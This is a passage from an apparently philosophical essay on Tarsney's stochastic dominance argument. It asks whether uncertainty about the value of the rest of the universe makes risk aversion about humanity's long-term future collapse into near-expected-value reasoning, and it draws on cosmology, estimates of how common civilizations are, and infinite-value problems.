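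Scott and Zibin calculate a closed universe's size from its curvature in *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* If it is nearly flat, it contains about 0.1 × |Ω|<sup>−3/2</sup> observable universes. If we take the DESI result at face value and assume a bell-shaped error, the probability that our universe is closed is only about 2 percent. Even if it is closed, there is a 99 percent probability that it contains more than about 1,500 observable universes, which is six times the 2011 bound.

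The preference for an open universe is fragile, though. Chen and Zaldarriaga report that it disappears if dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, has changed over time in a certain way. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the preference is about 2.4 standard errors with one analysis of the microwave background and less than 2 with another. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) also finds a mild preference for an open universe in recent work, but notes that the Planck satellite's microwave background data alone had suggested a closed one. It therefore seems wise to keep 251 observable universes as a cautious minimum.

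All of these figures assume that space beyond the observable universe resembles the part we can see. *Inflation and the Cosmic Microwave Background* calls this assumption reasonable for some distance, but gives no reason to expect the resemblance to continue forever.

### The spread compared with the stake

The following rough estimate is not Tarsney's. It assumes that a closed universe is at least 7,500 reachable regions in size and keeps the astronomer's prior above that minimum, so every curvature between zero and the observational limit is equally likely. The universe is 1.54 times the minimum size at three quarters of the limit and 8 times at one quarter. The middle half of the distribution therefore runs from about 11,500 to 60,000 regions, an interquartile range of about 48,000.

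Suppose a person knows the average value of a region. An average of only about 0.02 percent of the stake is then enough to make the spread in background value ten times the stake. If she knows the size of the average but thinks it equally likely to be good or bad, the spread is about 42,000 times that size, which hardly changes the result.

The spread alone is a little too generous here, because this distribution is lopsided. Its density is highest near the minimum size and falls quickly from there. To do as well near the minimum size as a Laplace background ten times as wide as the stake, the average region must be worth about 0.15 percent of the stake. (The calculation also leaves a sharp edge at the minimum. In reality, the measurements make smaller universes gradually less likely, and uncertainty about the average value blurs the edge further.)

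On Tarsney's reading of the bound, there would be about 33 times fewer regions, and the two requirements would be about 0.7 percent and 5 percent. The correction therefore considerably strengthens the case for a small stake.

Even an average of 0.15 percent may be hard to reach, because most regions may contain no such value. Suppose the best future of any other civilization is worth as much as humanity's, and one civilization in ten achieves it. Reaching the average would then require about one civilization for every 65 regions, or one for every two observable universes. If only one in a hundred achieves it, the average would require four or five civilizations in each observable universe.

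### How common civilizations are

Nobody has found another civilization, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. If there is on average one civilization for every two observable universes, there is about a 60 percent chance that ours contains no other. We should therefore expect to find none even if civilizations are common enough for humanity's future to be a small stake.

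Estimates of the number of civilizations differ enormously. The usual formula multiplies a series of factors, such as the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced the single guess for each factor with a range of possible values and found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

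By contrast, Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that rapidly expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They assume that such civilizations exist and prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, which would explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history.

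The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies, and a reachable region contains about 3 billion. If Hanson and his colleagues are right, each region will be divided among at least a hundred civilizations. Humanity's stake would shrink because it would be competing for only a small part of its region, and the rest of the universe would be crowded. The condition for a small stake would then be easy to satisfy. However, their conclusion rests on an explanation of why humanity arrived so early, and nobody has observed an expanding civilization.

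The more serious difficulty is that civilizations may be many orders of magnitude rarer than one in two observable universes. If the origin of life takes an extraordinary coincidence, a closed universe might contain thousands of observable universes and still have inhabitants only on Earth. Background value would then consist almost entirely of the value of Earth's past. A person's uncertainty about the value of Earth's past is tiny compared with the stake, so this possibility puts a narrow spike in her probability distribution for background value.

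Even a fairly small spike can prevent dominance. Suppose a person faces the earlier choice between half of the best possible future for certain and a 60 percent chance of all of it. She gives some probability to being alone in this way, and the rest of her distribution is a Laplace distribution with a spread ten times the stake. If she is alone, the certain half guarantees that the total reaches half the value of the best future, while the gamble offers only a 60 percent chance of that. If her probability of being alone is above about 2 percent, the gamble's advantage in a populated universe is too small to make up for this. Widening the rest of the distribution lowers that threshold, because the gamble then gains less at any particular total. With a spread a hundred times the stake, the threshold is about 0.2 percent.

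So the argument needs more than a large average number of civilizations. A person must also be nearly certain that humanity is not alone in the whole universe, or at least that something elsewhere has a value as uncertain as that of humanity's future. Being uncertain about how common life is does not help, because that includes being uncertain whether other life exists at all. The best reply is that the universe may be so large that even extremely rare events happen many times.

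### Much larger universes

The astronomer's prior uses very little physics. *Inflation*, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion that most cosmologists believe occurred in the early universe, suggests that the universe is much larger. Tarsney quotes the physicist Brian Greene, who writes that in many inflationary models, if the universe were shrunk to the size of the Earth, the part we can see would be much smaller than a grain of sand. If the grain is one millimeter across, the universe is more than 10<sup>30</sup> times the volume of the part we can see. The physicist Don Page extrapolated from one inflationary model to a lower bound of about 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 122 Hubble volumes, though he did not fully endorse it.

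Such models can affect a person's spread even if she doesn't believe them. Suppose she splits her credence between the distribution above, which has a minimum of 7,500 regions, and universes at least as large as Greene's.

| Credence in far larger universes | IQR in reachable regions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48,000 |
| 10% | 98,000 |
| 20% | 470,000 |
| 24% | 5 million |
| 30% | more than 10<sup>31</sup> |

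The sudden jump comes from the definition of the IQR. Once she puts more than a quarter of her credence on the far larger universes, the 75th percentile falls among them. The spread in value then exceeds the stake even if only one region in 10<sup>30</sup> contains a future as valuable as ours could be.

But the last row exaggerates what such a person is committed to. Her credence in immense universes does not smooth the other 70 percent of her distribution. If that 70 percent includes the possibility that humanity is alone, the spike remains, and she may still refuse the gamble. To shrink the spike below 2 percent, she must be almost certain either that the universe is immense or that life is not extremely rare, and an IQR above 10<sup>31</sup> regions does not guarantee that she is certain of either.

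Some people think that our own existence is evidence for a larger universe. *The Observer Strikes Back* uses a simple model in which each Hubble volume has a tiny chance of containing observers like us. A larger universe has more of these volumes, so it is more likely to contain us. The same reasoning weakens the hypothesis that humanity is alone, because a universe in which observers are extremely rare is less likely to contain us.

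A stronger version of the idea makes a universe's probability rise in proportion to the number of observers it contains. If observers are equally common everywhere, this means multiplying the astronomer's prior, V<sup>−5/3</sup>, by V. The result is V<sup>−2/3</sup>, and the probabilities no longer add up to a finite number. A person would have to be certain that the universe is larger than any given finite size. This conclusion would make any finite stake negligible, but it suggests that the reasoning has gone wrong.

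*Is Many Likelier than Few?* criticizes this kind of reasoning. It defends comparing complete physical theories by the number of observers they predict within our current horizon, so predicting observers we could never see doesn't count in a theory's favor.

### If the universe is infinite

An infinite universe may be the most likely possibility. In 2009, Vardanyan and colleagues put the probability that space is infinite between 67 and 98 percent. The lower figure mostly reflects their starting assumption that closed, flat and open universes were equally probable, since two of the three are infinite. Tegmark describes infinite space as a generic prediction of inflation. The DESI data also slightly favor an open universe, which would be infinite, although Chen and Zaldarriaga note that confirming an open universe would rule out one important form of inflation, in which the process continues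 forever in some places.

If the universe is almost exactly flat, astronomers can never show by observation that it is infinite. Scott and Zibin calculate that, unless the universe is measurably open, they can never show that it contains more than about 100,000 observable universes. Even a perfectly flat universe could be finite if space connects back to itself.

As a finite universe grows, and the uncertainty about its value grows with it, the gamble needs a smaller advantage to dominate. One might expect the advantage it needs to reach zero in an infinite universe, which would make this the strongest case for treating humanity's future as a small stake.

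The argument stops working if civilizations are equally common throughout infinite space, because there are then infinitely many of them. If their value is positive on average, the total is infinite whether humanity flourishes or dies out. If there are infinite amounts of both good and bad, the sum may depend on the order of addition, so there may be no total. When both options leave an infinite total unchanged, neither dominates the other, even if the gamble has a 99 percent chance of success.

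Someone who accepts that all infinite totals are equal would still have to consider the possibility that the universe is finite. Suppose she is 98 percent sure that the total is infinite. Her two options are tied if it is, so which one is better depends on the 2 percent chance that it is finite. If the gamble dominates in that case, it dominates overall. But hardly anyone would accept that all infinite totals are equal, because it implies that in an infinite universe it makes no difference whether a billion people live or die.

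A theory of infinite value has to avoid this result. One approach compares two universes place by place and adds up the differences. If they are identical except that humanity flourishes in one and dies out in the other, the first is better. This works well when both universes have the same background, but the dominance argument also has to compare a good outcome for humanity in one background with a bad outcome in another. If those backgrounds differ in infinitely many places, the differences may have no definite sum, and the theory may not rank the two universes. There is then no single scale of total value on which to measure a person's spread or her chances of reaching a given total.

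Another approach ranks infinite universes by their average value per unit of volume. That makes many different backgrounds comparable, but no finite change can affect the average, so humanity's future again makes no difference. A more refined theory might rank universes first by their infinite backgrounds and then by finite differences, but whether the near-expected-value result would hold depends on the theory's details.

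Tarsney assumes that the correct theory can make meaningful comparisons between infinite universes and that we could still be uncertain about their value. He acknowledges that nobody agrees on even the basic form of such a theory, and that extending his argument depends on which theory is right. He adds that infinite universes are at least as much of a problem for expected-value reasoning as for stochastic dominance. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to replace dominance with expected value, but it helps less against a risk-averse person who wants to keep half of humanity's best future for certain, because she needs only a reason to doubt that the gamble dominates.

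## The case that humanity's future is too large a stake

The obvious objection to calling humanity's future a small stake is that it could be very large. Bostrom estimates 10<sup>52</sup> lives, and other published figures run from about 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>54</sup>. The figures differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how far people will spread and whether minds will run on computers, and partly because some count years of life, or the people alive at one time, instead of whole lives. Tarsney commits himself to a spread of at least 10<sup>9</sup> LE. Bostrom's figure is 10<sup>43</sup> times that minimum, and even the lowest figure is a hundred trillion times that minimum.

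If the spread were 10<sup>9</sup> LE, a risk-averse person could refuse almost any gamble with the future. Suppose she can have half of Bostrom's future for certain or gamble on all of it. With a Laplace background, the gamble dominates only if its chance of failure is below 1 in 10<sup>x</sup>, where x is about 3 × 10<sup>42</sup>. With a Cauchy background, the chance of failure must still be below about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. A Laplace background would need a spread of about 1.7 × 10<sup>52</sup> LE for a gamble with a 60 percent chance of success to dominate.

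Doubts about Bostrom's figure do little to shrink the stake, because the stake depends on the best outcome that is possible, however unlikely. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom gives his own figure only a 1 percent chance of being right. He still concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (This understates his case. On his numbers, the reduction is worth about 10<sup>30</sup> lives, ten billion times more than he claims.)

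But 10<sup>9</sup> LE is a lower bound. Tarsney says that the spread may be "very much larger", and he needs only the lower bound for his conclusions about everyday choices. Comparing it with 10<sup>52</sup> means comparing a cautious minimum for the spread with a bold estimate of the stake. A bold estimate of humanity's potential raises the spread as well as the stake.

This reply shows that the spread could exceed the stake, but not that it does. Under the dominance argument, refusing the gamble is irrational for anyone who cares about total value, so even the smallest spread that a reasonable person could have must be large enough. Defending the argument would therefore require defending a minimum about 43 orders of magnitude higher than Tarsney's, and there are four reasons to think that nobody can do this, or that it would not be enough.

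### If civilizations are very rare

A high estimate of humanity's potential raises the spread only if other civilizations have similar potential. Suppose one such civilization arises, on average, in every 1,000 regions the size of the observable universe. If the whole universe is 250 times as large as the part we can observe, there is a 78 percent chance that it contains no other such civilization. In that case, humanity's future could contain nearly all the value that will ever exist.

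A handful of other civilizations would do little to change this. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to achieve a future as good as humanity's best or one with no value. The standard deviation of their total value is only about 1.1 times the value of humanity's best future, so a risk-averse person could still have good reason to refuse the gamble.

She may need only a small probability that humanity is alone. As the last section showed, about 2 percent can be enough to stop a 60 percent chance of the best future from dominating a guaranteed half of that future's value, even when the rest of her distribution has a spread ten times the stake.

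The best reply is that very few attitudes to risk would lead anyone to refuse the gamble at a 2 percent chance that humanity is alone. That figure applies to someone who cares only whether total value reaches a particular threshold, and only when the threshold falls within the range that humanity could produce alone. Another person might count every unit of value up to half of humanity's best future and give no weight to value beyond that. She is extremely risk-averse, since the second half of the future is worthless to her if humanity is alone. In that case she loses, on average, a fifth of the value of the best future by taking the gamble. But if the universe is populated, she doesn't know whether the total is already past her limit. Each additional life then has about an even chance of counting, and she gains about 4 percent of that value from the gamble. She refuses only if she thinks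 the chance that humanity is alone is more than about 17 percent.

The reply does not restore dominance, because a person who cares about a single mark may still refuse, but it shows that a small chance of being alone gives most risk-averse people no reason to refuse. It has less force against someone who thinks humanity is quite likely alone. Estimates of the frequency of life differ so much that a 17 percent probability of being alone is not unreasonable.

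### Futures worse than extinction

So far, we have assumed that the worst outcome is extinction, with a value of zero. But humanity might survive and create a future full of suffering. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, the stake V is 2G, where G is the gap in value between flourishing and extinction.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the philosopher Wilkinson treats a future of immense misery as a real risk. He thinks future people are more likely to try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and that they will succeed more often than chance would predict. But he allows that a pessimist could expect the opposite.

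A bad future can matter more than the doubling of the stake suggests, because a risk-averse person gives the most weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose she can choose between half of the best future for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the worst future, a probability p of the best one, and human extinction otherwise. With a Laplace background, the exact condition from Mu and colleagues gives the following values of p.

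| | No chance of the worst future | 10% chance of the worst future |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble is better on average | above 0.500 | above 0.600 |
| Gamble dominates, spread of 100G | from 0.502 | from 0.603 |
| Gamble dominates, spread of 10G | from 0.517 | from 0.632 |
| Gamble dominates, spread of G | from 0.667 | never |

With a spread of 10G, the risk of misery nearly doubles the advantage the gamble needs, from about 3.5 percent to 6.4 percent. With a spread equal to G, the gamble does not dominate even if it leads to the best future in the remaining 90 percent of cases. The chance of the worst future would have to be below about 7 percent for any such gamble to dominate.

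Defenders of the small-stake view can reply that a factor of two hardly matters when estimates of the spread differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and that civilizations elsewhere might also create terrible futures, which would widen the spread. If every civilization is equally likely to reach the best or the worst future, the stake and the spread are both twice what they would be if each had an even chance of the best future or nothing, so the stake is no larger relative to the spread.

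If misery is possible but unlikely, it raises the stake more than it raises the spread in the value of the rest of the universe. Suppose each civilization has a 45 percent chance of the best future, a 45 percent chance of dying out and a 10 percent chance of the worst future. The stake is twice what it would be if each had an even chance of the best future or extinction, but the standard deviation for a single civilization is only about 31 percent higher. About 510 independent civilizations, instead of 220, are then needed for the spread to be ten times the stake. Needing more civilizations is a modest obstacle to treating the stake as small if civilizations are common, but a serious one if they are rare.

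### A future with no expected value

Doubling the stake still assumes that there is a best and a worst possible future. Wilkinson argues that there may be neither, and that the probabilities a person assigns to ever better and ever worse futures should shrink so slowly that the future's expected value is undefined.

The best-known gamble of this kind is the *Pasadena game*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the player gains 2, on the second she loses 2, on the third she gains 8/3, and on the fourth she loses 4. The payoffs keep alternating between gains and losses, and after the second they keep growing. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

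1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The series approaches about 0.69 when its terms are added in this order, but reordering them can make it approach any number. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one, so the game has no expected value. The Cauchy distribution has none either, because its positive half contributes positive infinity and its negative half contributes negative infinity.

Wilkinson first considers the possibility that somebody will one day play a Pasadena game with moral value as the payoff. If this had any probability above zero, the whole future would have no expected value. But he doesn't rest his case on this, because a person might know that nobody will ever play such a game. It may also be reasonable to assign zero probability to one peculiar distribution of chances, even if it would be overconfident to rule out any particular *amount* of value.

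Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the distant future. Beyond some point, perhaps a thousand years from now or perhaps a billion, our evidence supports no specific predictions. If life survives until then, it may have spread into many clusters, such as settled planets in different galaxies. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so clusters far enough apart will eventually be unable to affect each other, and no ordinary disaster could then destroy them all. He assumes that in any period each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The amount of value depends on the clusters' combined lifespan. In the simplest version, an average year in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad.

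He approximates the result with what he calls the *Aquila game*. Its probability density for a value v is

p(v) = a / (c + |v|<sup>3/2</sup>)

where a and c are positive constants. Far from the center, the chance of a value more extreme than some level falls only by a factor of ten when the level rises by a factor of 100. The positive and negative halves again contribute infinite amounts of opposite sign.

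The approximation fits the model only if clusters start new ones at exactly the rate they die out. If they start new ones faster, they may never all die out, which would make the total infinite. Wilkinson sets infinite totals aside, and the remaining finite totals have thin tails. If clusters die out faster than they start new ones, the tails are also thin and the expected value is finite.

Uncertainty about the founding and death rates largely restores the case. If the death rate exceeds the founding rate by d per year, one cluster and its descendants last for a total of 1/d cluster-years on average. Suppose someone thinks every value of d between 0 and 1 percent is equally likely. The average of 1/d over that range is infinite, so there is still no finite expected value, although the tails are thinner than those of the Aquila game.

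Wilkinson considers the objections that endless growth may be physically impossible, that one event might destroy every cluster at once, and that the reachable region is finite, according to standard cosmology. He replies that we don't know these things. Some physicists, for example, take seriously the idea that a civilization could create new universes. Any probability that the model is right is enough to give the overall distribution its tails. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the distribution becomes lopsided but keeps both tails.

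The Aquila game undermines the near-expected-value result. Tarsney's theorem covers options with finitely many possible payoffs, so there is always a best and a worst payoff, and V is finite. In the Aquila game V is infinite, and no background density stays within a fixed factor of itself over an infinite distance. If an option makes survival more likely and survival leads to the Aquila game, the upside and downside are both infinite, so their ratio is also undefined.

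Widening the background cannot solve this problem, although it solves most others like it. Anyone who keeps playing the Aquila game will eventually be down by more than any given amount. Suppose, for contradiction, that some independent background makes it dominant to play the game once. Choose a number T so large that the background has only a 1 percent chance of being below −T and a 1 percent chance of being above T. Now let someone play repeatedly, stopping when her accumulated payoff falls below −2T. If a single play never lowers the chance of reaching any level, neither does each further play, because her earlier results only shift the level she needs. So the chance that her total, payoff plus background, ends below −T should never rise above 1 percent. But when she stops, her total is below −T unless the background exceeds T, so the chance is at least 99 percent, which contradicts the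 assumption that such a background exists.

A person whose only rule is never to choose a dominated option could therefore prefer either extinction or survival, however uncertain she was about the rest of the universe. This objection differs from the earlier ones, where a larger background could always compensate for a larger stake. But it depends on futures that are bad without limit. If only the good side were unlimited, enough background uncertainty could still make survival dominant.

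Dominance would still rank some options. Wilkinson describes a choice between saving a child's life and doing nothing, where the distant future has the same distribution either way. Saving the child adds the same amount to every possible total, so it dominates, and no theorem is needed to show this. Making good futures more likely than bad ones, while holding the chance of survival fixed, also dominates.

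Expected value theory does no better, because on its own it cannot rank any two options that lead to such a future, even identical ones. Wilkinson proposes a stronger theory that agrees with expected value theory wherever expected values exist. He also considers abandoning risk neutrality. Someone whose utility is the cube root of total value, for instance, has a finite expected utility for the Aquila game and can rank survival against extinction. The heavy tails are therefore at least as much of a problem for people who maximize expected value as for people who are averse to risk.

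Perhaps the best reply is to ask how much credence the model deserves. Suppose a person gives it one chance in a billion and otherwise thinks that survival would produce a good future of limited size. With a Laplace background ten times as wide as the value of that future, survival lowers her chance of reaching a given total only for totals so bad that she gives them a probability of about one in a billion or less. As with bell-shaped backgrounds, she can refuse without violating dominance, but only because of possibilities she hardly believes in. The reply doesn't work against someone who finds the model quite plausible.

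### Causes shared with distant civilizations

Everything so far has treated the rest of the universe as independent of what happens to humanity, as Tarsney's framework requires.

But much of what makes distant value uncertain also makes the value of humanity's future uncertain. Nobody knows which kinds of beings are conscious. If digital minds are not, an enormous population of them is worth nothing, whether it lives in another galaxy or descends from us. Whether technologically advanced civilizations tend to turn out well also affects both values. A person who is unsure about such things can therefore have an extremely wide distribution for background value, yet have very little uncertainty about it that is independent of the value of humanity's future.

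Suppose that digital minds are equally likely to be conscious or not, and that most advanced civilizations consist of them. If they are conscious, humanity's best future is worth G and the rest of the universe is worth about 1,000G. If they aren't, both are worth nothing. The spread in the universe's total value is then about 1,000 times the stake, which seems more than enough to make a 60 percent chance of the best future dominate a guaranteed future worth half as much.

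But the two options differ only if digital minds are conscious, and in that case the 1,000G is a known amount added to both. The comparison therefore depends on how uncertain the person would still be about the background if she knew that digital minds were conscious. If this remaining uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, her chances of a total of at least 1,000.25G are as follows.

| Leftover spread | Half for certain | 60% chance of the best future |
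|---|---|---|
| 0.1G | 49.2% | 30.3% |
| 10G | 25.9% | 26.1% |

With a leftover spread of 0.1G, the certain half is far more likely to reach that total, so the gamble cannot dominate. With a leftover spread of 10G, the gamble dominates by a slim margin at this total and every other total its success could affect. The overall spread is about 1,000G or somewhat more in both cases.

A shared cause is a bigger problem if it determines whether survival is good or bad. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that advanced civilizations tend to turn out well. If they do, humanity's survival is worth G and the rest of the universe about 1,000G. If they don't, survival is worth −G and the rest of the universe about −1,000G. Survival is therefore worth 0.6G on average. If the value of the rest of the universe were independent of the value of survival and followed a Laplace distribution, a spread of G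 would be enough for survival to dominate extinction.

With the shared cause, dominance requires a leftover spread of just over 2,000G, or about 2,700G for a Cauchy distribution. The shared uncertainty makes dominance harder because a very low background is evidence that civilizations turn out badly, in which case humanity's survival makes a bad total worse. Only a leftover spread about as wide as the gap between the two states weakens that evidence enough for dominance.

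The general rule is simple when the payoffs are small compared with the leftover spread. Choosing one option over another changes the chance of reaching a total t by approximately

β(t) × E[D | B = t]

where β is the density of background value B, and D is the difference between the two options' payoffs. For an option to dominate, it must remain better on average after the person learns the value of the rest of the universe, *whatever that value turns out to be*. When the background is independent of the payoffs, learning it changes nothing, so the option only has to be better on average to begin with.

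Defenders of the small-stake view can answer that humanity's prospects are probably only weakly connected to those of distant civilizations, because human psychology, institutions and luck may matter more than any tendency that all civilizations share. The person in the example starts with odds of four to one that survival is good, so evidence from the background would have to shift those odds against survival by more than a factor of four to change her mind. For someone who is 99 percent confident, the shift would have to be more than a factor of 99.

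But the rule applies to every possible total, including ones so terrible that a general tendency toward misery might be the most natural explanation. Uncertainty about the size of the universe doesn't solve this problem, since a larger universe multiplies whatever average value the shared cause produces. Solving it requires another source of extreme value, both good and bad, that provides little evidence about humanity's prospects. The welfare of wild animals on planets without civilizations might be one, if its value could be comparable to that of entire civilizations.

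## The case that the size of the prize often does not matter

Most of the gambles discussed so far ask a person to give up a large part of humanity's future for a chance of more. Hardly anyone faces such a choice. A donor with a million dollars, or a graduate choosing a career, can usually either do some modest good or make humanity's survival very slightly more likely. The stake in these choices is still astronomical, because the outcomes range from extinction to a long future, but it need not be small compared with the spread.

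Tarsney compares a safe option that saves s lives for certain with a long shot that has a small probability p of securing a future worth a, and otherwise achieves nothing. If the long shot dominates for some value of a, it also dominates for any larger value with the same p, because raising a only improves the long shot. A person who had to take the long shot therefore still has to take it when the prize is larger, even if a grows to many times the spread.

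### The Necessity Theorem

A larger prize may also fail to make the long shot dominant. Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem describes when background uncertainty is enough to make an option dominant, and his Necessity Theorem states a condition that every dominant option must meet.

For any two options O and P, let M be the largest amount by which choosing O over P raises the chance of reaching any given level of local payoff. O may do worse at other levels, and these shortfalls reduce the chance that the total, including background value, reaches a given mark. Let D be the largest such reduction. The theorem is that O can dominate P only if M is greater than D.

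Background uncertainty only averages O's advantages, so they can never raise the chance of reaching any total by more than M. At the total where the shortfalls lower this chance the most, the advantages must offset a loss of D.

For the long shot, M is p, since only the long shot offers any chance of a payoff above s. The long shot falls short because it reaches s only with probability p, whereas the safe option guarantees it. That guarantee affects whether a given total is reached only if background value falls short of the total by no more than s. D is therefore (1 − p) times the highest probability that background value falls in any interval of length s.

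When s is small compared with the spread, that highest probability is about s times the peak density of background value. Half of the probability lies within one interquartile range, so the average density there is 0.5/IQR. The peak is 1.39 times this average for a Laplace distribution and 1.27 times for a Cauchy. Tarsney rounds the result to a simple rule of thumb for when the long shot can dominate:

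p > s / IQR

The prize does not appear in the rule at all. With a Laplace background, the condition R ≤ S from Mu and colleagues gives the exact threshold, which shows how much the prize matters:

p ≥ (1 − e<sup>−s/b</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−a/b</sup>)

For small s, the numerator is about s/b, or 1.39 times s/IQR. The prize affects only the denominator, which is close to 1 once a is several times b. The numerator is twice the minimum from the Necessity Theorem, because when the background is at its center, winning the prize helps a person reach the critical total only in the half of cases where she would otherwise fall short. For a Cauchy background and an enormous prize, the threshold is about 1.45 times s/IQR. The following thresholds are for s = 100 lives and b = 10<sup>11</sup> LE.

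| Prize (LE) | Long shot is better on average above | Long shot dominates from about |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.05 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1.58 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 10<sup>52</sup> | 10<sup>−50</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

When the prize is small, a long shot needs almost the same probability to dominate as it needs to have the higher expected value. Beyond about 10<sup>12</sup> LE, a larger prize still raises the long shot's expected value but no longer lowers the probability it needs to dominate. Tarsney calculates that with a Laplace scale of 1,000, even a 1 percent chance of an infinite good obliges a person to give up a sure benefit of only slightly more than 10.

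### A billionth and a far smaller chance

In Tarsney's main example, a person can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the probability of existential catastrophe by 10<sup>−9</sup>, with Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> future lives as the prize. The rule of thumb requires a spread of about 10<sup>11</sup> LE, and a Laplace background requires 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Tarsney thinks it plausible, "though perhaps not indisputable", that uncertainty about the total value of the universe is at least this great.

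This spread is 41 orders of magnitude smaller than the prize, so a donor may have to reduce extinction risk even if humanity's future is worth far more than everything else in her background.

Earth's past might provide enough uncertainty by itself. If more than 10<sup>21</sup> vertebrates have lived, an uncertainty of only 10<sup>−10</sup> LE about the average value of their lives produces a spread of 10<sup>11</sup> LE in their total value. The possibility that humanity is alone in the universe therefore weakens the argument much less here than it did in choices about half of the best future. It still puts a spike in the distribution of background value, but the spike is very wide compared with 100 lives.

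If the person can reduce the risk by only 10<sup>−30</sup>, the expected gain is still 10<sup>22</sup> lives. But the long shot now needs a spread of about 10<sup>32</sup> LE to dominate, and Tarsney finds it more plausible that she is permitted to save the 100 lives instead.

He applies the same reasoning to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use superhuman powers to repay you with an enormous reward. If you doubt the stranger, he promises more. An expected-value maximizer must eventually hand over the wallet, unless her confidence in the promise falls as fast as the reward grows. Someone who only avoids dominated options can keep the wallet once her confidence is below the threshold, however large the promised reward.

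This protection weakens as the spread grows. If the spread is ten times Bostrom's future, as it must be for that future to count as a small stake, the threshold for giving up 100 lives falls to about 10<sup>−51</sup>. She must then accept even the chance of 10<sup>−30</sup>. A modest probability that humanity is alone would let her refuse again. If that probability is 2 percent, and her uncertainty about Earth's past has a Laplace scale of 10<sup>16</sup> LE, the threshold rises to about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>.

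Tarsney expects critics to complain that his theory already requires too much at probabilities of 10<sup>−9</sup>. He replies that the arguments against choosing dominated options are much stronger than intuitions about tiny probabilities, so such a requirement would be an important discovery, not a reason to reject the theory. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he argues that a general refusal to trade sure goods for tiny chances of vastly greater ones conflicts with three very plausible principles. That argument is about the general refusal, so it need not rule out refusing at 10<sup>−30</sup> in one particular case.

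### When survival is already likely

So far, humanity has died out unless the long shot succeeds. More realistically, humanity has some chance q of surviving if the person saves the lives, and a chance q + p if she reduces the risk instead. Tarsney's general formula for comparing options covers this case too. Reducing the risk changes her chance of reaching a total t by

p × Pr(t − a ≤ B < t) − (1 − q) × Pr(t − s ≤ B < t) − q × Pr(t − a − s ≤ B < t − a)

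where B is background value and Pr is probability. The first term is the benefit of the extra chance of survival. The other two are the cost of not saving the s lives, first if humanity dies out and then if it survives.

When the prize is much larger than the spread, these two costs affect very different totals. The s lives matter for totals close to the background value alone if humanity dies out, and for totals higher by about a if it survives. The benefit of the extra chance of survival therefore never has to outweigh both costs at their worst at once. With a Laplace background, the threshold is approximately s/b multiplied by q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. This is at least half the threshold when extinction was the default, and never more than that threshold. If survival is already 90 percent likely, a threshold of 10<sup>−9</sup> becomes 0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

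Uncertainty about the size of the future makes a bigger difference. With a Laplace background, a future worth much more than the spread b counts fully toward the threshold, while one worth much less counts roughly in proportion to its size. The relevant p is therefore close to the added chance of a future larger than the spread, rather than just the added chance of survival. If only one in a hundred surviving civilizations achieves such a future and the rest achieve almost nothing, the donor who could save 100 lives needs a spread of about 10<sup>13</sup> LE instead of 10<sup>11</sup>.

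### Marginal and decisive choices

The argument works for the donor because her choice is *marginal*, meaning that she gives up only a modest good for a slightly better chance of a long future. A choice is *decisive* when what the person gives up is itself existential in scale.

To compare the two, we can divide s by p. This gives the number of lives a donor would have to give up to raise the probability of a long future from 0 to 1 at the same rate. For a donor who gives up 100 lives for a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, that number is 10<sup>11</sup>. As a rule of thumb, the spread must exceed this number.

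In a decisive choice, the amount given up is always large, because p cannot be more than 1. Someone who trades half of the best future for a chance of all of it gives up at least half the value of that future. Putting s = V/2 and a = V into the exact formula gives the same threshold as before, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−V/2b</sup>), so the spread must again be comparable to the whole stake.

The table below shows how choices change from marginal to decisive, assuming a Laplace background with a scale of 10<sup>12</sup> LE and a prize of 10<sup>52</sup> LE.

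| Value of the sure option (LE) | Long shot is better on average above | Long shot dominates from about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−50</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 1 million | 10<sup>−46</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 8 billion | 8 × 10<sup>−43</sup> | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>−40</sup> | 63% |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>−39</sup> | 99.995% |

Donations, research grants and career choices belong near the top of this table. They weigh a modest good against an existential one, and how much of the modest good a person must give up depends on how far a given amount of money or work reduces the risk. The civilization in the opening example faces a decisive choice, because its safe option is a long future. A world government would also face one if it could either guarantee a safe but permanently limited future or risk everything for a much larger one.

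Policies that could kill everyone now alive fall between these cases. Eight billion lives are a small sacrifice compared with a spread of 10<sup>12</sup> LE, but not compared with Tarsney's minimum of 10<sup>9</sup> LE. If the background is a Laplace distribution with that minimum spread, a person could refuse to sacrifice those lives unless the chance of success were at least about 99.998 percent.

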